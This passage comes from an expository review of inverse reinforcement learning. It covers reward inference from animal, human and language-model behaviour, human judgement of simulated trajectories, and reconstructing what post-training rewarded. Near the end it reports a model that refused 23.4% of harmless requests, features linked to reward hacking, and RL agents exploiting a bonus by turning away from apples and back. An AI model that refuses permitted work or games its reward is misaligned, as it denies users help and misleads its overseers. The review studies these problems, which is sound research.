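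The method that best predicted the naive discounter's actions inferred a nearly useless reward. Because its network didn't start out as an optimal planner, it didn't have to interpret rewards in the usual way. It could learn to treat high numbers as marking places to avoid, or use some other encoding, as long as the inferred rewards used the same one. The network and its inferred rewards would then predict well together, even on new maps, but an optimal planner given only the rewards would go to the wrong places. By contrast, the near-exact algorithm collected 96% of the reward but predicted only a quarter of the actions. Many squares have several equally good moves, which lowers every method's accuracy, but that doesn't explain why this algorithm predicted so much worse than the networks.

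Shah and colleagues conclude that the benefit of learning biases is much smaller than the loss from using a network that plans imperfectly. With the optimal demonstrator, the near-exact algorithm obtained 98.1% of the maximum reward and the learned planners 86–89%. The comparison is more favorable to learning when averaged across demonstrators. The near-exact algorithm did well with all the demonstrators that had no added noise, because even a biased agent shows where the best square is if it eventually reaches it. But with the noisy version of the optimal demonstrator, it obtained only 8.7%, while the planner learned from known rewards obtained 91.4%. These experiments used small simulated grids and thousands of demonstrations, far more than anyone is likely to have for one person.

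### When the model is only slightly wrong

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, prove that with the standard decision models, a nearly correct model is not guaranteed to give a nearly correct reward. They compare rewards using a STARC distance, scaled so that two rewards are at distance zero if they rank all policies the same way and at distance one if they are exact opposites.

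Small errors in the policy, which may come from a slightly wrong decision model or from limited data, can lead to large errors in the inferred reward. For any decision model in which behaviour changes smoothly with the reward, two rewards can be almost the maximum distance apart and still produce policies as close together as we like. Suppose leaving a jam is worth 0.01 more to a driver than waiting. A soft-optimal driver then leaves 50.25% of the time. If leaving is worth 0.01 less than waiting, the driver leaves 49.75% of the time. The preferences are opposite, but even after watching 10,000 jams, an observer's estimate of how often a driver leaves would have a standard error as large as the gap between these two rates. A driver who cares so little would lose almost nothing in absolute terms from the mistake, but it counts as the largest possible error here because STARC distances don't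 measure the strength of preferences.

Mistakes about the discount factor can do more damage. Skalse and Abate prove that if the observer's value differs at all from the agent's, the inferred reward can be at least 0.5 from the true one, as long as actions affect what happens next. For example, the agent that turns left to reach L or right to reach R might go left 75% of the time and have a discount factor of 0.99. An observer who assumes 0.98 could infer a reward of 197.1 for turning left and −200 for arriving at L. With the assumed discount factor, left is worth 197.1 − 0.98 × 200 = 1.1 more than right, which reproduces the 75%. With the agent's real discount factor, left is worth 0.9 less than right, and a simulated agent would go left only 29% of the time.

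The problem arises from rewards that no sensible observer would choose, as with the other theorems about ambiguity. If the observer allowed only a reward for reaching L, the same mistake would raise the estimate of that reward from 1.11 to 1.12. Skalse and Abate accept that restricting the rewards may avoid some of their negative results, but the restricted set has to contain the true reward. They also prove a similar result for small errors in the transition dynamics. Errors in the noise scale only rescale the inferred reward, so they are harmless by Skalse and Abate's measure, as *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) had already established.

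Experiments suggest that errors often grow more gradually than in the worst case. Skalse and Abate cite a 2021 study in which Chan and colleagues tried many decision models from psychology. Wrong models led to large errors in the inferred reward, but the errors shrank as the models became more accurate. Improving a decision model is therefore worthwhile even if nobody can perfect it.

### False beliefs that look like preferences

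The inference uses the transition dynamics both for what happens on the road and for what the driver expects to happen. Economists usually assume that these are the same. Suppose jams affect 20% of motorway trips, but the delivery driver believes they affect half, and so takes the motorway on only 54% of mornings. An observer who assumes that the driver knows the true rate, and who knows the rewards for the back road and for leaving a jam, will infer a motorway reward of −1.51 instead of −1. This overstates the driver's dislike of the motorway by the equivalent of five minutes' driving.

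A simulated driver with this reward and correct beliefs takes the motorway on exactly 54% of mornings, so comparing behaviour can't reveal the mistake. Telling the real driver the true jam rate might reveal it. If the driver had overestimated jams and believes the true rate, motorway use should rise to 66%, but if the driver really dislikes the motorway, it should stay at 54%. Unlike an ordinary transfer test, this one changes the driver's information and leaves the roads the same. An observer who already knew the driver's rewards could also infer from the 54% that the driver believes half of all trips meet a jam.

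Mistaken assumptions about which options an agent knows of cause similar errors. If a driver who has never heard of the back road takes the motorway every morning, an observer who assumes that the driver chose between them will infer a strong preference for the motorway. Skalse and Abate cite work by Freedman, Shah and Dragan showing that mistakes about the available options can sometimes be catastrophic for reward inference.

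*The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) studies how far behaviour determines an agent's whole model of the world, including its beliefs about how events affect one another. Several world models usually fit the same behaviour, so the paper works out the set of actions an agent might take after its environment changes, rather than a single prediction. For the driver given accurate traffic information, that set would include both 54% and 66%.

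### Agents that are still learning

An agent's beliefs can also change while the observer is watching. Giles and Chan (2020), in *Accounting for Human Learning when Inferring Human Preferences*, found that this can help the observer. In their simplest example, an agent chooses between two actions. One usually produces an apple and the other a banana, but sometimes the outcomes are switched. If the agent doesn't yet know which action usually produces which fruit, its first choice reveals nothing about its preference. If it gets a banana and then tends to try the other action, it probably prefers apples.

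An experienced agent's choices become less informative as its actions become less reliable. When each action produces either fruit half the time, the agent has no reason to favor either action, so its choices reveal nothing about which fruit it prefers. The learner still reacts to the fruit it has just received, so its response is equally informative however often the outcomes are switched.

Watching an agent learn can even distinguish rewards that differ only by potential shaping, which affects how an agent learns but not how it finally behaves. Giles and Chan compared four such rewards in a small environment. Watching an experienced agent gave no information about which reward it had, but watching a fairly consistent learner over 500 trajectories eventually identified the right one with near certainty. This required the observer to know the learner's update rule and that all its initial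 estimates were zero.

Observers inferred the reward poorly when they mistook a learner for an experienced agent. In a 5 × 5 grid with 25 possible rewards, an observer who assumed a fixed policy started with a 4% probability on the right reward and had raised it only slightly after 181 trajectories from a learner. Observers who modelled the learning did much better, even if they were somewhat wrong about how quickly information about later rewards affected earlier choices. For one learner, observers who assumed a wide range of values for this speed still gave the right reward a probability of at least 20%.

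The errors were worst early on, before the learner's behaviour had settled, which is a good reason to let people practise before recording demonstrations. In this grid, learners revealed more than experienced agents when agents chose noisily, but less when choices were consistent. Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, study the problem more generally, assuming only that the learner's average regret falls towards zero or that its policy approaches a soft-optimal one. Under these assumptions, they prove guarantees for some inference methods and show that no guarantee is possible in other cases.

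### Several goals mistaken for one

Animals also change what they are trying to do. Suppose a mouse in a maze always alternates between a water port and its home. An observer who assumes a single reward that depends only on location will conclude that the mouse likes both places equally. A simulated mouse with this reward may visit each place as often as the real one, so comparing total visits would not distinguish them. But the simulated mouse chooses afresh every time, so half its trips could be to the place it has just visited, which the real mouse never does.

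Several research groups have studied this problem using recordings of mice in a dark labyrinth with 127 locations. Ten of the mice were short of water and could drink at one location, at most once every 90 seconds. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Switching Rewards and History Dependency*, Ke, Wu and colleagues (2025) model the mouse as switching between several hidden modes, each with its own reward. The chance of switching depends on the current mode and location, so a mouse that has just drunk can become more likely to look for something else. Within a mode, the reward and policy can also depend on the last few locations.

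*Probabilistic Recurrent Intention Switching Model* (Sheng, Zhu and Boedecker, 2026) replaces these switching rules with a small neural network that keeps a running summary of the mouse's history. With three modes, the model found one that leads to the water, one that leads home and one that wanders without a clear destination. The third is plausible because *Mice in a labyrinth show rapid learning, sudden insight, and efficient exploration*, the study that produced the recordings, found that the mice spent about 90% of their time in the maze exploring and kept exploring even without a reward. *Multi-intention Inverse Q-learning for Interpretable Behavior Representation* (2023) found that a model that switches between goals predicts these mice's behavior better than one with a reward that changes smoothly over time. For mice with free access to water, it inferred modes labeled "exploring"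 and "tired".

Sheng and colleagues compared the models by held-out log-likelihood, where numbers closer to zero are better. The model with a single reward scored −0.87, Ke and colleagues' model scored −0.73, and Sheng and colleagues' own model scored −0.65. If these are averages per step, as their size suggests, the models gave the mouse's actual moves typical probabilities of about 42%, 48% and 52%. These scores are good evidence against one fixed reward for each location. But none of them comes from a free-running simulation, and the switching models can use the mouse's real history to infer its current goal.

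The newest score may be even easier to achieve. Sheng and colleagues' network estimates the mouse's goal at each step from its location and action at that step. If the test score uses those estimates, the model's prediction already draws on the move it is supposed to predict.

The likelihoods also don't show how many goals the mice have. The score improved with every added mode, reaching −0.52 with six. Sheng and colleagues chose three because the gains shrank after that and the modes were easy to interpret. Extra modes can improve the fit without being goals, just as the hidden states in Bruijns and colleagues' mouse model predicted behaviour without any reward.

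Sheng and colleagues tested their model on a simulated agent whose goals were known, with mixed results. The agent headed for one corner of a grid, but each time it hit a barrier it became more likely to give up and head for the opposite corner. Their model predicted the agent's behaviour best. Its error in inferring the value of each location was smaller than a single-reward method's for the agent that had given up (5.60 against 6.74), but larger for the agent still pursuing its original goal (2.40 against 2.06).

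An apparent change of goal may also reflect something the observer left out of the state, such as thirst or the time since the last drink. The water port stays dry for 90 seconds after each drink, so even a mouse that wanted only water would have good reason to leave it. The mouse's location alone can't show whether it has stopped wanting water or knows the port is dry.

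## Asking people to judge simulated behaviour

When the original agent is a person rather than an animal such as a mouse, researchers can show them simulated behaviour and ask what they think of it. The simulation can include events that are too rare or dangerous to wait for, so the answers can cover situations missing from the log. For example, researchers can find out how a driver would feel about new roads without changing any real ones.

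Answering is also behaviour, so interpreting the answers still requires a decision model. A driver who liked delay and always said the opposite of what they wanted would give the same answers as an honest driver who disliked delay. But the assumption that people usually mean what they say is easier to defend than the assumption that they drive optimally.

### Inventing behaviour to ask about

Labelling random simulations would waste most of a person's time. *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior* (Reddy, Dragan and colleagues, 2019) introduced a method called ReQueST that searches for the simulations most worth asking about. The paper illustrates it with the trolley problem, in which someone can divert a runaway train from a track with several people on it to a track with fewer. Suppose that in every recorded case one track was empty, or the train was already on the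 track with fewer people. Someone who wants to minimise deaths and someone who refuses to cause a death would have made the same choices. A case with a few people on the other track and more ahead would distinguish them, even if it has never happened.

The method has four steps.

1. Record an agent acting at random, and fit a model of the starting states and transition dynamics. This model also gives a probability $p(\tau)$ for any trajectory $\tau$.
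2. Train several neural networks on a few labelled demonstrations to classify each transition as good, neutral or unsafe. Each class has a fixed reward, and the networks' average prediction gives the reward model.
3. Search for the trajectory that maximises $J(\tau) + \lambda \log p(\tau)$, where $J$ measures how useful a label would be and $\lambda$ sets how realistic the trajectory has to be.
4. Ask the user to label each transition in it, retrain the networks, and repeat until the user is satisfied.

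Reddy and colleagues use four versions of $J$. The examples in the table come from a task in which an agent must reach a goal on a flat map without entering a trap.

| $J$ favours | Purpose | Places it asked about |
|---|---|---|
| High predicted reward | Find behaviour the model overrates | A far corner beyond the goal, then the goal |
| Low predicted reward | Add examples of unsafe behaviour | The trap |
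| Disagreement among the networks | Get labels likely to change the model | The edges of the goal and the trap |
| Novelty | Cover behaviour unlike any labelled so far | The corners of the map |

The far corner shows why it helps to ask people about behaviour with high predicted rewards. The demonstrations moved up and to the right towards the goal, so the first reward model predicted even higher rewards further in that direction. A label of "neutral" corrected this prediction before any agent acted on it.

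In the test, the agent started in the opposite corner, close to the trap. Baselines trained only on judgements of behaviour from the training environment never learned that the trap was unsafe, and their agents failed 75% of the time. ReQueST classified every unsafe state correctly, and its agent never entered the trap. The other two tasks were a car-racing game and handwritten digit recognition, which used 5 to 9 for training and 0 to 4 for testing. Across the three tasks, ReQueST achieved at least twice the baselines' final performance.

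The map and digit tests favour ReQueST, because the baselines could get almost no human feedback on the conditions they were later tested in. When Reddy and colleagues tested the same reward models under the training conditions, ReQueST did no better than the baselines and sometimes did worse. ReQueST did help in the racing game, where the training and test conditions were the same, mostly because the baselines rarely drove off the road and so learned little about driving there.

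The "users" in all three tasks were programs that knew the true reward. On the map, each query was a single jump from the start to another point, much further than the agent could move in one step. A program can still label the landing point, but the impossible jump might confuse a person. In the racing game, the search produced incomprehensible clips until Reddy and colleagues made it start from real scenes and stay close to what the dynamics model predicted.

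### Real judges and a blurry simulator

Rahtz, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments using Human Feedback*, repeated the exercise with paid contractors. The agent sees a three-dimensional arena in first person and has to eat three apples, one of them behind a gate, without falling off the edge. Twenty contractors spent 160 hours exploring the arena to provide data to train a simulator. Labelling 700 simulated clips took another 10 hours. For each clip, a contractor drew a curve showing how well the agent was doing at each moment.

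The agent trained with ReQueST ate two of the three apples per episode on average, compared with one for an agent acting at random. A standard reinforcement learning agent trained on the true reward ate all three, but fell off the edge more than 900 times while learning. Training with ReQueST involved 3 to 20 times fewer falls, all by contractors exploring the arena.

The simulator was good enough to train a fairly competent agent, but its faults affected the labels. Apples flickered in and out of view, and long clips sometimes degraded into a jumble of colours. Contractors had instructions to draw a zero if they couldn't see what was happening, and to treat a doubtful apple as absent. Some of the labels therefore reflect picture quality rather than the agent's behaviour.

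Testing the reward model on more labels of the same kind doesn't reliably expose such errors. Rahtz and colleagues found that a reward model's error on held-out curves poorly predicted how well the agent would perform. They attribute this to inconsistent curves and to clips that didn't represent the situations the agent would meet. A model that has learned to give blurry apples a low reward will also score well on held-out clips with blurry apples. The researchers eventually chose the reward model's settings by running agents in the actual arena, which they acknowledge wouldn't be possible in a real application.

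Another problem was that the curves measured progress, which people can easily judge, rather than reward. Contractors drew them higher as the agent got closer to an apple, so an agent that maximised the total height would walk up to an apple and stay there. Rewarding changes in height, a form of potential shaping, would have given the agent almost nothing for standing still. Rahtz and colleagues instead added a large bonus whenever the predicted reward was high and then suddenly dropped, as it does when an apple disappears. Some agents collected the bonus by approaching an apple, turning sharply away and turning back again.

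### Designing the environment along with the question

Comparing two trajectories is often easier than scoring one. Tung, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *CRED*, ask people which of two robot trajectories they prefer, and design the environment so that the answer will be informative. They assume that a trajectory's reward is a weighted sum of its features, such as its length and the distance over grass, and that people choose between trajectories by the usual exponential rule. If $w$ stands for the unknown weights, $H$ for uncertainty (entropy) and $I$ for the person's answer, the method looks for

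$$\max_{\theta}\; \max_{\xi_A,\,\xi_B}\; \big\{ H(w) - \mathbb{E}_I[H(w \mid I)] \big\}$$

where $\theta$ describes the environment and $\xi_A$ and $\xi_B$ are the two trajectories. The quantity in braces is the amount of uncertainty that the answer should remove.

The left-right example shows why the environment matters. Suppose an observer thinks it equally likely that a person likes reaching L or likes turning left. Both theories predict the same answers in the original layout, so asking there can't distinguish them. With the destinations swapped, the first theory predicts that the person will prefer the left-hand trip 25% of the time, and the second predicts 75%. An answer now removes an average of 0.19 bits of the observer's initial one bit of uncertainty and moves the odds between the theories from even to three to one.

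CRED finds such questions by sampling many possible sets of weights from its current estimate and keeping a few that differ widely. It plans the best trajectory for each set, so the trajectories are what people with different preferences would want and are more relevant than random movements. It then picks the most informative pair. An outer search repeats this in different environments, for instance by changing a road from grass to gravel.

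Tung and colleagues first tried CRED on simulated users with known weights. The correlation between true and inferred rewards, measured over a range of possible features, reached 0.998 for landing a spacecraft in wind, 0.979 for carrying coffee across a cluttered table and 0.906 for delivering food. In most comparisons, CRED did better than methods that used a fixed environment or chose environments at random. In the delivery task, however, random trajectories in random environments were competitive, probably because they didn't have to reach the destination and so covered more combinations of features.

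In a later study, 25 people answered six questions per task with each of three methods. The table gives the medians.

| | CRED | Random trajectories and environments | Best current guess, fixed environment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward correlation, coffee | 0.97 | 0.75 | 0.51 |
| Reward correlation, delivery | 0.78 | 0.57 | 0.38 |
| Mental workload | 1.83 | 2.67 | 2.33 |
| Ease of choosing, out of 7 | 6.0 | 4.5 | 5.0 |

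Six answers are impressively few, though CRED's advantage over random trajectories in the coffee task was not statistically significant. Tung and colleagues told the participants to prefer keeping the coffee away from electronics and to prefer not crossing asphalt, so the experiment shows that people can communicate an assigned preference through their choices, but not that the method can discover their own. The contractors in the apple experiment were also following instructions.

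Even the score for an assigned preference is hard to interpret. The researchers' reward, including its penalty for distance, made a stretch of asphalt twice as bad as the same stretch of grass, but participants heard only that grass might be less energy-efficient. Someone who chose sensibly but minded grass more than the researchers did would lower the correlation. With real preferences, people may also care about features that aren't on the list, such as the noise a robot makes on gravel.

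### Preferences written in words

A sentence such as "likes red objects" is easier for a person to check than a list of numerical weights. *PREDICT* (Aroca-Ouellette, Mackraz and colleagues, 2024) uses a language model to infer preferences in this form. An agent attempts the user's task using the current list of preferences. If its trajectory differs from the user's, the language model revises the list to explain the difference and the agent tries again, up to three times. The method also splits compound preferences into parts, so that one mistake doesn't discredit the rest.

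The method then checks each part against several of the user's past trajectories. The language model scores each comparison from −2 (the trajectory strongly contradicts the preference) to +2 (it strongly confirms it). After at least two comparisons, the method drops any preference that averages below 0.25, so it also drops preferences that the other trajectories neither support nor contradict.

In a small grid, simulated users collected objects with shapes and colours they liked. PREDICT's agent achieved 69% of the possible improvement over an agent with no preferences, but the overlap between its list of preferences and the true list was only 0.49 on a scale from zero to one. Users also picked up objects they didn't care about that lay on the shortest path. The language model's input included the objects a user had collected but not the path, so it could infer that the user liked objects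 that were merely convenient. Checking against other trajectories helps because the same irrelevant shape or colour shouldn't keep turning up on the route. This checking improved performance by 2 to 7 percentage points across this task and two writing tasks.

The writing tasks show that different verbal descriptions of preferences can fit the same behaviour, just as different reward functions can. For a user who wanted summaries in the style of a tweet, PREDICT tended to infer a liking for hashtags, emojis and attention-grabbing phrases. An agent given the user's earlier texts as examples, with no stated preferences, did better than PREDICT on summaries and equally well on emails. Combining the two methods worked best. No people took part in any of the experiments. GPT-4o played the users in the writing tasks and also inferred their preferences in the main experiments, so it probably interpreted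 a phrase like "sharply critical" similarly in both roles.

### Using simulations to explain a reward

Researchers can also reverse the exercise by scoring trajectories with the inferred reward and asking people what it seems to reward. *Explaining Learned Reward Functions with Counterfactual Trajectories* (Wehner, Oliehoek and Cavalcante Siebert, 2024) shows two short trajectories that start in the same state and then diverge, along with the average reward for each. In its example, a car that drives straight gets 4 and one that swerves gets 2. A viewer might conclude that the reward penalises swerving, or that it penalises getting close to the other lane. Another pair, in which the car swerves the other way, would help to separate these explanations.

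Wehner and colleagues choose pairs of trajectories by six criteria, including a large difference in reward, similar behaviour and a starting point where the choice matters. They tested the explanations on a reward that adversarial IRL had inferred for rescuing people from a burning building. They used a neural network instead of a human viewer, gave it 46 hand-picked features of each trajectory and trained it on 800 pairs. Its predictions for new trajectories correlated with the actual rewards at 0.60 at most, explaining no more than 36% of the variation. Carefully chosen pairs were much more informative than random ones, and the most important criterion was a large difference in reward.

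A person probably wouldn't study 800 pairs, but might need fewer. Some of the shortfall may also come from the reward itself, which often scored similar-looking situations differently. A viewer who noticed this would have learned something important, even if they couldn't predict the scores.

Studies suggest that watching an agent is not enough for people to work out its goals. Lage, Lifschitz and colleagues (2019), in *Exploring Computational User Models for Agent Policy Summarization*, showed 147 people samples of an agent's behaviour and asked what it would do in other states. In a simulation of HIV treatment with disguised names, they were right 33–45% of the time, when guessing would have given 25%. Most looked for a similar case and copied its action, without considering what the agent was trying to achieve. In a grid of coloured squares, more people tried to work out the goal. The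 20 who described doing so were right 66% of the time, compared with 27% for the 11 who described matching similar cases. These groups were small, and because people chose their own approach, the difference may partly reflect who understood the task.

More focused explanations can help. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents Using World Models* (2025) reports that when people saw a situation in which an agent would have done what they wanted, they were better at finding what in the environment had caused it to fail. This kind of explanation covers the agent's policy rather than its reward. *RewardExplainer* (2026) tests explanations of reward models by adding or removing the feature that supposedly matters and checking whether the reward changes in the predicted direction. This is a better test than asking whether an explanation sounds convincing, but the language model that makes the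 edits may change other things too.

### Saying, doing and being driven

Even with a perfect simulator, people may approve of one thing and do another. Their answers can also depend heavily on the scene, as in the trolley problem, which Reddy and colleagues give as an example of an informative question. *What we say and what we do* notes that people will accept one death to save five if it takes only the flick of a switch, but almost everyone refuses in the footbridge version, which, according to *Virtual Morality*, involves pushing a large man off a bridge to stop the trolley. A reward model that counted only deaths would treat these as the same case. An answer also doesn't necessarily reveal the reason for it, and *Untested Assumptions and Tenuous Evidence* criticises the habit of labelling "do something" answers utilitarian and "do nothing" answers deontological. According to *Virtual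 Morality*, it remains unclear how well such judgements predict action.

Driving studies provide more direct evidence. In *Do You Want Your Autonomous Car To Drive Like You?*, Basu, Yang and colleagues (2018) found that people preferred a car that drove much more defensively than they did. They preferred the style they mistakenly believed was their own. Florida Atlantic University's *Do Passengers Want Self-Driving Cars to Behave More or Less Like Them?* describes a survey in which most people similarly wanted a less aggressive version of their own driving.

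People who misjudge their own style are poor judges of whether a simulated agent resembles them. They might reject an accurate simulation of their driving, insisting that they never follow so closely, and recognise themselves in one that drives more cautiously than they do. To check whether the behaviour matches, researchers should compare it with recordings of their actual driving.

The preference for a defensive car is harder to interpret. Perhaps people drive more aggressively than they would like, out of habit or impatience, and their judgement is a better guide to what they value. They may also want something different as passengers, because they can't brake and don't know what the car is about to do. In that case, the reward inferred from their driving could be correct, and they could still be miserable riding in a car that follows it. A robotaxi's design should therefore depend more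 on what passengers say about the ride, but their answers are weak evidence about why they tailgate when they drive.

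## Inferring and re-simulating the objectives of language models

A language model is a program that writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Researchers can run it in the same situation a thousand times and compare it with a copy saved before its training, which they can't do with a human driver. Here the trained model is the original agent, its responses are the observed behaviour, and the aim is to work out what its training rewarded.

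### Text as a sequence of choices

*Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (Sun and van der Schaar, 2025) describes text generation as a Markov decision process. The state is the text so far, the action is the next token, and the transition appends that token to the text. If the text is "The color of the sky" and the model picks "is", the next state is certain to be "The color of the sky is". An observer therefore knows the transition dynamics and only has to infer the reward. The prompt is the starting state and the response is a trajectory, though some studies simplify this by treating the whole response as a single action.

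Most of a model's behaviour comes from the enormous amount of text it first learned to predict. The inferred reward is meant to explain what changed in a later stage, often reinforcement learning from human feedback. In that stage, people compare responses, a reward model learns to predict their choices, and the language model trains to score highly. As in the training of the drawer-opening robots, a penalty of strength $\lambda$ keeps the model close to its starting point $\pi_0$. If training reaches its optimum, rearranging the formula for the robots' policies gives the reward for answering prompt $x$ with response $\tau$. With $\pi_E$ for the trained model and $Z(x)$ for the factor that makes the probabilities add up to one, it is

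$$\frac{R(x,\tau)}{\lambda} = \log\frac{\pi_E(\tau \mid x)}{\pi_0(\tau \mid x)} + \log Z(x)$$

Suppose the starting model gives a long answer to some question half the time, and the trained model does so 80% of the time. The logarithm of the ratio is ln(0.8/0.5) = 0.47 for the long answer and ln(0.2/0.5) = −0.92 for the short one, so the long answer is worth $1.39\lambda$ more. The last term is the same for every answer to a given prompt, so we can't determine it from the model's responses. This means we also can't infer from them whether the model would rather receive one question than another.

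This reward describes only the change between the two models. If both are polite in 99% of their responses, the inferred reward for politeness is zero. Anyone who read the reward as a full list of what the trained model values would miss the behavior it already had before this stage of training.

### Telling two models apart

Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *IR³*, estimate this reward from samples alone. For each prompt, they collect one response from the trained model and four from the starting model. A neural network gives each response a score $r$, and these scores determine the probability that response $i$ is the one from the trained model:

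$$P(i) = \frac{e^{r(x,\tau_i)}}{\sum_j e^{r(x,\tau_j)}}$$

Fitting adjusts the network to make the correct response as probable as possible.

A set with one response from each model shows why this recovers the logarithm of the ratio. Suppose one response is long and the other short. The chance that the trained model wrote the long one and the starting model the short one is 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.40, and the chance of the reverse is 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.10. The best guess therefore assigns an 80% probability to the trained model having written the long one. The network's scores give this probability when the long response scores 1.39 higher, because $e^{1.39}$ is about 4, the ratio of 0.40 to 0.10. The term $Z(x)$ cancels, so the observer doesn't have to add up the probabilities of every possible response.

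To test the method, Beigi and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B, an open model released by Meta in 2023, on five known reward models in turn and reconstructed each reward from the resulting behaviour. As a forward check, they trained a new model on the reconstructed reward, using the same starting model and settings, and compared it with the model trained on the original reward.

| Known reward model | Rank correlation of true and reconstructed rewards | Divergence between new and original models | True reward lost | Win rate of new model |
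|---|---|---|---|---|
| RM-HH | 0.87 | 0.025 | 0.13 | 48.5% |
| RM-Ultra | 0.89 | 0.021 | 0.06 | 49.2% |
| RM-Safe | 0.86 | 0.028 | 0.16 | 47.8% |
| HelpSteer2 | 0.88 | 0.023 | 0.10 | 48.9% |
| ArmoRM-8B | 0.81 | 0.034 | 0.26 | 45.8% |

The divergence measures how much the models' output probabilities differ, and is zero for identical models. The win rate is how often GPT-4, acting as judge, preferred the new model's response to the original's. The true and reconstructed rewards also agreed 84–88% of the time on which of two responses was better. The rank correlation rose from 0.79 with 5,000 contrasting examples to 0.89 with 50,000, after which it stopped improving.

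These are good results, but a win rate near 50% shows only that the judge liked the two models about equally. A terse assistant and a chatty one could also tie. A second comparison better shows how similar the models are.

| Model | Divergence from original | True reward | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 0.046 | 2.15 | 18.2% |
| Imitation of the original's responses | 0.044 | 3.78 | 38.5% |
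| Retrained on the reconstructed reward | 0.024 | 4.41 | 48.1% |
| Direct preference optimisation | 0.018 | 4.52 | 49.6% |
| Original trained model | 0 | 4.55 | 50% |

Retraining recovered 94% of the original's gain in true reward but reduced the divergence only by about half, from 0.046 to 0.024. These figures are probably averages per token, because if 0.046 were the figure for whole responses, the starting model would have won at least 35% of comparisons against the original, not 18%. Over a response of 200 tokens, 0.024 per token adds up to 4.8. Someone who knew the original and retrained models' probabilities could then usually tell which of them had written a response, with typical odds of about 120 to one.

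Direct preference optimisation matched the original model slightly more closely than Beigi and colleagues' method did. It trains a model to favour the original's responses over the starting model's, without building a separate reward. Beigi and colleagues expected this result, and say the advantage of their method is that it produces a reward researchers can analyse. But the result also means that the closeness of the match is no reason to prefer an explanation with an explicit reward.

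### A match built into the method

There is a more basic problem with the forward check. Suppose the network has learned the ratio perfectly. Training the starting model on that reward, with the matching penalty, multiplies each response's probability by the ratio:

$$\pi_0(\tau \mid x) \times \frac{\pi_E(\tau \mid x)}{\pi_0(\tau \mid x)} = \pi_E(\tau \mid x)$$

The result is the original model, whatever that model is. This would hold even if someone had produced the second model by having the first imitate Victorian novels or by scrambling some of its parameters. The reconstructed reward is a version of the log-policy reward, measured relative to the starting model.

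A successful forward check therefore shows that the network estimated the ratio well and that the new training run worked. Either step could have failed, and retraining on inferred rewards often has in control tasks. But success isn't evidence that the original model was pursuing the reward, or even that a reward had shaped it. The correlation with the known reward is better evidence, because the known reward played no part in the reconstruction. However, Beigi and colleagues had trained the original models exactly as the formula assumes, and an outside auditor of a commercial model may not know how its developer trained it.

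A different starting model would make the test harder. Suppose another model gives long answers only 20% of the time. The reconstructed reward makes long answers worth 1.39 more, which multiplies their odds by four, from 1:4 to 1:1, so the second model should give long answers half the time after training. But if the original training used no reward and had the model imitate texts in which 80% of answers were long, the same training would take the second model to 80%. Both explanations fit the change in the first model perfectly, so only the second model's results can distinguish them. Beigi and colleagues repeated their procedure with Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B and got similar results, but they fitted a new reward for each, so they didn't test any of those rewards on a model it hadn't been fitted to.

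New kinds of prompt would test whether an inferred reward still predicts the model's behaviour beyond the questions it was fitted to. A reward fitted to everyday questions could favour long answers because people like detail, or because long answers to those questions happened to be more accurate. An observer could retrain a model on that reward, record how it answers programming questions, and then check whether the original model answers them the same way. The reward network can score every prompt differently, so success on familiar prompts doesn't guarantee success on new ones.

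Stronger optimisation would be a way to look for errors in the reward. Halving the penalty squares the ratio, so the odds of a long answer rise from 4:1 to 16:1, a probability of 94%. If the reconstruction were perfect, the true reward would produce the same increase. In a benchmark, a control trained equally hard on the true reward would show whether any further change came from errors in the reconstruction.

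In *Beyond Imitation*, Li, Vu and colleagues (2025) show that a log-ratio can be useful beyond the behaviour it came from. They train a model to imitate 100,000 demonstrations and save a copy halfway through. The reward for each token is its log-probability under the finished model minus its log-probability under the halfway copy. Without the second term, every extra token would add a negative number and the reward would favour very short responses. In one example, they changed a correct calculation of overtime pay so that it multiplied by 2.2 instead of 1.2, and the reward dropped at the wrong digit. Further training on this reward improved all four models they tried.

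They also prove that, under certain assumptions, imitation training is equivalent to a form of IRL, and conclude that the model has implicitly learned a reward. But the proof doesn't tell us much about objectives, because any policy's log-probabilities can be treated as its reward. The experiment shows that pushing a model further in the direction it was already moving can improve it, but this might also be true of a model that has no representation of where its training is leading.

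Beigi and colleagues also put their reward to practical use. They split the reward network's internal activity into interpretable features and looked for those that were unusually active in known cases of reward hacking, where a response scores highly without being good. In one overly cautious model, these features included stock refusals and safety phrases. Retraining with a penalty on such features cut refusals of harmless requests from 23.4% to 8.2%, while refusals of harmful ones rose slightly, from 89.8% to 91.2%. The repair is valuable, but it is weaker as evidence about the original objective, because penalising stock refusals would probably reduce refusals whatever had caused them.

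### One change, many rewards

An earlier reconstruction shows how much the choice of data can contribute to the result. In *Insights from the Inverse*, Joselowitz, Majumdar and colleagues (2024) studied two small language models, with 70 million and 410 million parameters, trained to avoid toxic text. They looked for a reward that scored the trained model's non-toxic responses well above the untrained model's toxic ones. The rewards they recovered classified sentences as toxic or not with 84% and 89% accuracy. But the researchers had paired toxic responses with non-toxic ones, so a reward fitted to those pairs would learn to detect toxicity even if training had mostly changed something else about the models.

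They then retrained each model on its recovered reward. In the smaller model, the original training had reduced the probability of a toxic response from 12.4% to 6.7%, and the recovered reward reduced it to 6.2%. For the larger model, the figures were 23.7%, 22.2% and 22.3%. The second match is closer but less impressive, because the original training had hardly changed the larger model, so there was little to reproduce.

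Joselowitz and colleagues saved a reward function after each of 60 passes through the data. Eight of these functions classified sentences about equally well, but some gave large penalties for toxic sentences and others gave large bonuses for clean ones. The researchers regard this variety as a strength, with each function reflecting a different human preference. That seems too generous, since all eight came from one fitting run on the same data. Some of the differences may not matter, because subtracting a constant from every reward can turn a bonus for clean text into a penalty for toxic text without changing how the trained model would behave on a given prompt.

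In *The Alignment Auditor*, Bou, Patel and colleagues (2025) keep track of this ambiguity by inferring a distribution over possible rewards instead of choosing one. Each reward is a weighted sum of features taken from the language model's internal activity. They begin with a broad bell curve for each weight, which represents their uncertainty about its value. They then update the curves in five rounds by comparing the trained and untrained models' responses to the same prompts.

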